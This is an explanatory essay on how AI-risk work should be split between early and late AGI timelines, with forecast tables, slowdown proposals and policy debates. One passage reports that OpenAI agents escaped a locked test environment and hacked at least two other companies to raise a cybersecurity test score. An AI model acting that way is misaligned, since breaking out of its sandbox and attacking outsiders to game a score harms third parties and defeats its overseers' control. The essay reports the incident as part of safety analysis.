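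The children would still need about 23 years to be born, grow up and train. At the same pace, AI would make 230 years' worth of progress in that time. Enhanced people might live excellent lives in such a world, but nobody would need them to rescue it. So the project can reduce the risk from AGI only if AGI comes late and ordinary researchers can't give people enough help with it.

### Reasons that don't depend on AGI

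Benson-Tilsen thinks society should judge germline engineering by whether it would be good for the children and whether society could handle it well, and should mostly leave AI out of the decision. One of his reasons is that having children to solve a problem risks treating them as tools, especially if the pressure comes from society rather than their parents.

His main argument on those grounds is that the research could also improve health. Scientists would use nearly the same laboratory methods to lower the risk of disease as to raise intelligence, and far more parents want healthy children than want geniuses. He expects that strong methods would save at least hundreds of thousands of lives if many people used them. The health benefits also give other people reasons to pay for much of the research, so donors worried about AI could concentrate on the parts nobody else will fund.

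But many of the health benefits would arrive even later than the research. A child born in 2043 with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease might not benefit until about 2113. The mixture puts the chance that AGI won't have arrived by then at only about 5%, and AGI could have cured the disease or killed the person long before. The fertility benefits would come much sooner, because a couple who could have a child only with laboratory-made eggs would benefit as soon as the child was born.

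## How should preparation be divided between early and late AGI?

Anyone preparing for AGI has to decide how slow a project can be and still be worth starting. Germline engineering is an extreme case, but a PhD, a new law or a treaty can also take years to do any good. If a project is useful only when it takes effect before AGI arrives, its expected value is the chance that it does so multiplied by the good it would then do.

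The table shows that chance based on three forecasts weighted equally, on the same forecasts with 60% of the weight on the early one, and on LEAP's answers.

| Time until the project pays off | Equal mixture | Mixture weighted towards early AGI | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 years | 65% | 50% | 92% |
| 15 years | 39% | 22% | 76% |
| 24 years | 28% | 13% | 60% |

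Under the equal mixture, the 24-year project must do about 3.3 times as much good as the one-year project to be worth the same. This factor rises to 6.4 with the extra weight on early AGI and falls to 1.6 with LEAP's answers. For someone certain of the early forecast, it is more than 200.

A factor of 3.3 is not very hard to reach, since a project whose effect grew by about 5% a year would reach it over the 23 extra years. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AGI.

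### Why not put everything into the fastest work?

Extra money usually helps a project less as its budget grows. Suppose four kinds of work take 1, 5, 15 and 24 years, would be equally useful if finished in time, and gain the same benefit from each doubling of their budgets. The best division gives each a share proportional to its chance of finishing in time, which is about 41%, 29%, 17% and 12% of the money under the equal mixture. If returns fall more slowly, so that four times the money buys twice the benefit, the 24-year work should get only about 5%.

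Funders can divide their money badly between early and late AGI even if they all share the same correct forecast. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen points out that if each funder supports only the top few projects on its own list, they will all choose projects that would help soon. A project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets nothing. Researchers stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, so funders see few good ones. To avoid this, each funder has to consider what the others already fund.

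Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible AGI arrival date, while individuals do whatever suits them best. In his volcano analogy, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts this year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years, but different people can work on each.

### What favours work on early AGI

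The world is least prepared for AGI that arrives soon. Relatively few people work on AI safety and governance, so one more person probably makes more difference now than in ten years. People preparing for early AGI can also make specific plans, because they know which companies, officials and kinds of model would be involved.

Postponing fast work also makes it less likely to finish in time. Under the equal mixture, waiting five years to begin a one-year project cuts its chance of finishing in time from 90% to 61%, while the same wait cuts a 15-year project's chance only from 39% to 32%. Someone who could do either, but only one at a time, should usually do the fast one first.

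But fast work can go out of date. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, then stays useful for only five years because its designers fitted it to today's models. It matters only if AGI arrives in those five years, which has about a 30% chance under the mixture, hardly better than the 24-year project's 28%. Developers can update some safeguards easily, but an agreement with a particular minister may be worthless after an election. Ord thinks that by 2035 an investment bust could have led to other companies taking the lead in AI, China could have caught up in chips, and double-digit unemployment could have made strict regulation popular.

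Benson-Tilsen has a bleaker reason to prepare for late AGI. He thinks nobody will solve alignment within five years, so everyone will die if AGI comes that soon. He concludes that people who can't help in that time should work on something that could help in 20 or 50 years. Few researchers are so sure that early AGI would be fatal. Even if he is right, his argument supports delaying AGI at least as strongly as it supports long-term research, since a delay could turn an early arrival into a later one.

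### What slow work can achieve

Ord's examples of slow work, several of them drawn from experience, include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing a PhD, writing a book and rising to a senior position in government. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord believes it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. About ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord needed someone to explain what it was. Hundreds of people now work in it.

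These examples are all successes, and most new organisations and fields don't grow like that, so a fair estimate of what slow work achieves has to include the ones that failed. But the examples show that a few years of effort can sometimes achieve far more than 3.3 times what a person could achieve directly.

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He later thought there was no time to write another book, but now finds that argument weaker. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. That risk lowers the book's expected value by about 20%. Under the equal mixture, the reduction would be 35%, which is still less than the difference in value between a good book and a mediocre one.

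### Are people who work on AI risk too focused on early AGI?

Ord thinks governments and most of society do too little to prepare for early AGI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much. He hears many more appeals for work that would help within a year or two than for work that would take ten, though he admits that he doesn't know how the whole community divides its time.

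The reader who gave AI an even chance of fully automating AI research within five years disagreed. They thought most people should concentrate on early AGI, partly because the danger is greater if AGI comes soon. They also argued that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work that takes a long time often doesn't help if AGI comes early.

Better tests and security developed for early AGI would probably still be useful if AGI came late, because people can keep improving them. Political work is less likely to stay useful, since a campaign built around this year's officials and companies may have to start again in 2032. People rushing to meet a two-year deadline also won't lay the foundations of a new field unless they set out to.

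Another reader thought the community was preparing badly even for early AGI. Many people study problems other than alignment, such as how to share power or wealth after AGI, without asking who would put their answers into practice if AGI came in three years. The reader argued that if AGI is that close, more research won't help much and the best response is to gain time.

### Which measures could help soonest?

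The times in this table are rough estimates for a first useful result. Most of the measures also have a harder version that takes much longer.

| Measure | First useful results | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Months | Getting evaluators into every leading company |
| Incident reporting | Months to a year | Making reports compulsory and comparable |
| Security at AI companies | Weeks to a few years | Keeping out a determined foreign government |
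| Alignment research | Months to decades | Finding ideas that nobody has had yet |
| Training people | One to six years | Giving them senior experience |
| New institutions | Three to fifteen years | Earning enough trust to be obeyed |
| International agreements | One year to more than ten | Checking that countries comply |

Outside testing can produce useful results quickly. In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two months later, METR published findings on Anthropic's pace of progress that changed several forecasts. Security can improve quickly too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved staff to security in November while it delayed training its next model, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security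 issues in its own systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Laws take longer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The White House has already agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a treaty limiting AI would need a way to detect cheating.

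Ord thinks people give up on that problem too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side could photograph them. Countries might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips in front of each other's inspectors. Secret chips would still be a problem, as secret bombers would have been, but few people have spent a full day thinking about how to find them.

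The rule that a project counts only if it finishes before AGI is too strict for some of these measures. Unfinished treaty talks can still give two governments a way to contact each other in a crisis, and a partly trained evaluator can run some tests. The quick measures also depend on earlier slow ones. For example, METR could examine Anthropic this autumn only because people had spent years building it.

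### Proposals to gain time

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (ITPro, *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*). Wiblin decided not to sign it, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks. He pointed out that society would have very little time to prepare even if AGI took until 2036.

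Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against pausing too early, but it would be hard to apply, since nobody knows which year will be the last in which a slowdown would help.

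The question became more urgent in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused the company's model training in response. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

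The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company falls behind if it slows down alone and gains a lead if it continues while others wait. Even leaders who want more time therefore have a reason to keep going.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that its first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped rivals sign together, but it also committed them to almost nothing.

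**Amodei's November plan** is more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead he wants laws for the leading companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five parts:

- companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents;
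- the government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies;
- companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one;
- models that reached certain levels of ability couldn't go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months and couldn't work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The true effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

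Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, so investors didn't seem to mind.

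Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that a company can be trusted to restrain itself while it profits from the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he noted that Amodei was worried about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because government penalties back up bank supervisors.

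Karpf's objection is right about voluntary evaluators, who depend on the company's permission. It applies less to the November plan, which would give testers legal power to block a model. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations. But Congress has passed neither proposal, and Karpf's criticism holds until a law exists. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic.

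*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July, describes the US and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it, though it considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for.

One reader praised the scenario's detail but questioned its politics. The scenario seems to require that by 2028 the leaders of both countries see superintelligence as a real prospect and as part of their rivalry, but most politicians still treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader also thought that a government frightened enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies instead, because that promise would be easier to explain to voters. This is a serious weakness in a plan that may have only a year or two to win support, although another incident like OpenAI's could change opinion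 faster than any scenario.

The next table shows how much a delay would help projects of different lengths. It uses the equal mixture and assumes that all progress towards AGI stops now and later resumes where it left off.

| Time until the project pays off | No delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 65% | 76% | 100% |
| 15 years | 39% | 42% | 65% |
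| 24 years | 28% | 30% | 40% |

A short delay mainly helps projects that would finish within about five years, so people who want a delay should have such projects ready. A six-week delay would add only about half a percentage point to the five-year project's chance of finishing in time, even if every company in the world waited. Real delays would also slow progress less than the table's figures imply, because researchers could keep having ideas and companies could keep buying chips.

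Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause ends automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a good case for lifting it. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire if many companies advanced to just below the limit and raced ahead as soon as it was lifted. But one that lasted for years might come to seem normal and discourage investors from betting on its repeal.

### The cost of planning for the wrong date

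People who plan for late AGI and get it early will be left with unfinished degrees, draft treaties and institutions without staff, and they can't make up the lost time. People who plan for early AGI can still change course if it comes late, but their haste will have set them back. For example, someone who skips a five-year PhD in 2027 and begins it in 2032 will finish in 2037 instead of 2032. Under the equal mixture, that delay cuts the chance of finishing before AGI from 65% to 48%.

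People who think only the next two years matter may also be too willing to give up a principle to please the current government or the leading company. Ord warns that both may have lost their power by the time AGI arrives, while the people who compromised will still have to live with the result.

Warnings that name a year can also lose credibility if the year passes without the predicted event. One reader asked why *AI 2027* used that year when its authors' median forecasts were later. An author answered that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The reader feared that the public would remember only a failed prediction and ignore the next warning. Someone else replied that it can be prudent to warn people about an early danger even when it is less than 50% likely.

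Both points are reasonable. Even under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, 2027 could easily end without TED-AI. If it does, people who heard only the year may stop listening when another few years of preparation would be most useful. Forecasters can reduce this danger by saying how likely they think the year is to pass without TED-AI.

People also tend to choose the plan they would regret least, which Ord considers a mistake. Someone who spends four years on a project that AGI makes pointless will feel foolish, but the project may still have been the best choice given what they knew. The same is true of someone who prepares an emergency plan that nobody needs for 20 years.

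Some measures don't require anyone to choose a date. A law could require stronger security once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether that happens in 2027 or 2045. Lawmakers who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still agree on such a rule, and if the late forecasts are right, it would cost companies little for years. But before a model reaches that level, someone has to write the rule and train the people who would enforce it.
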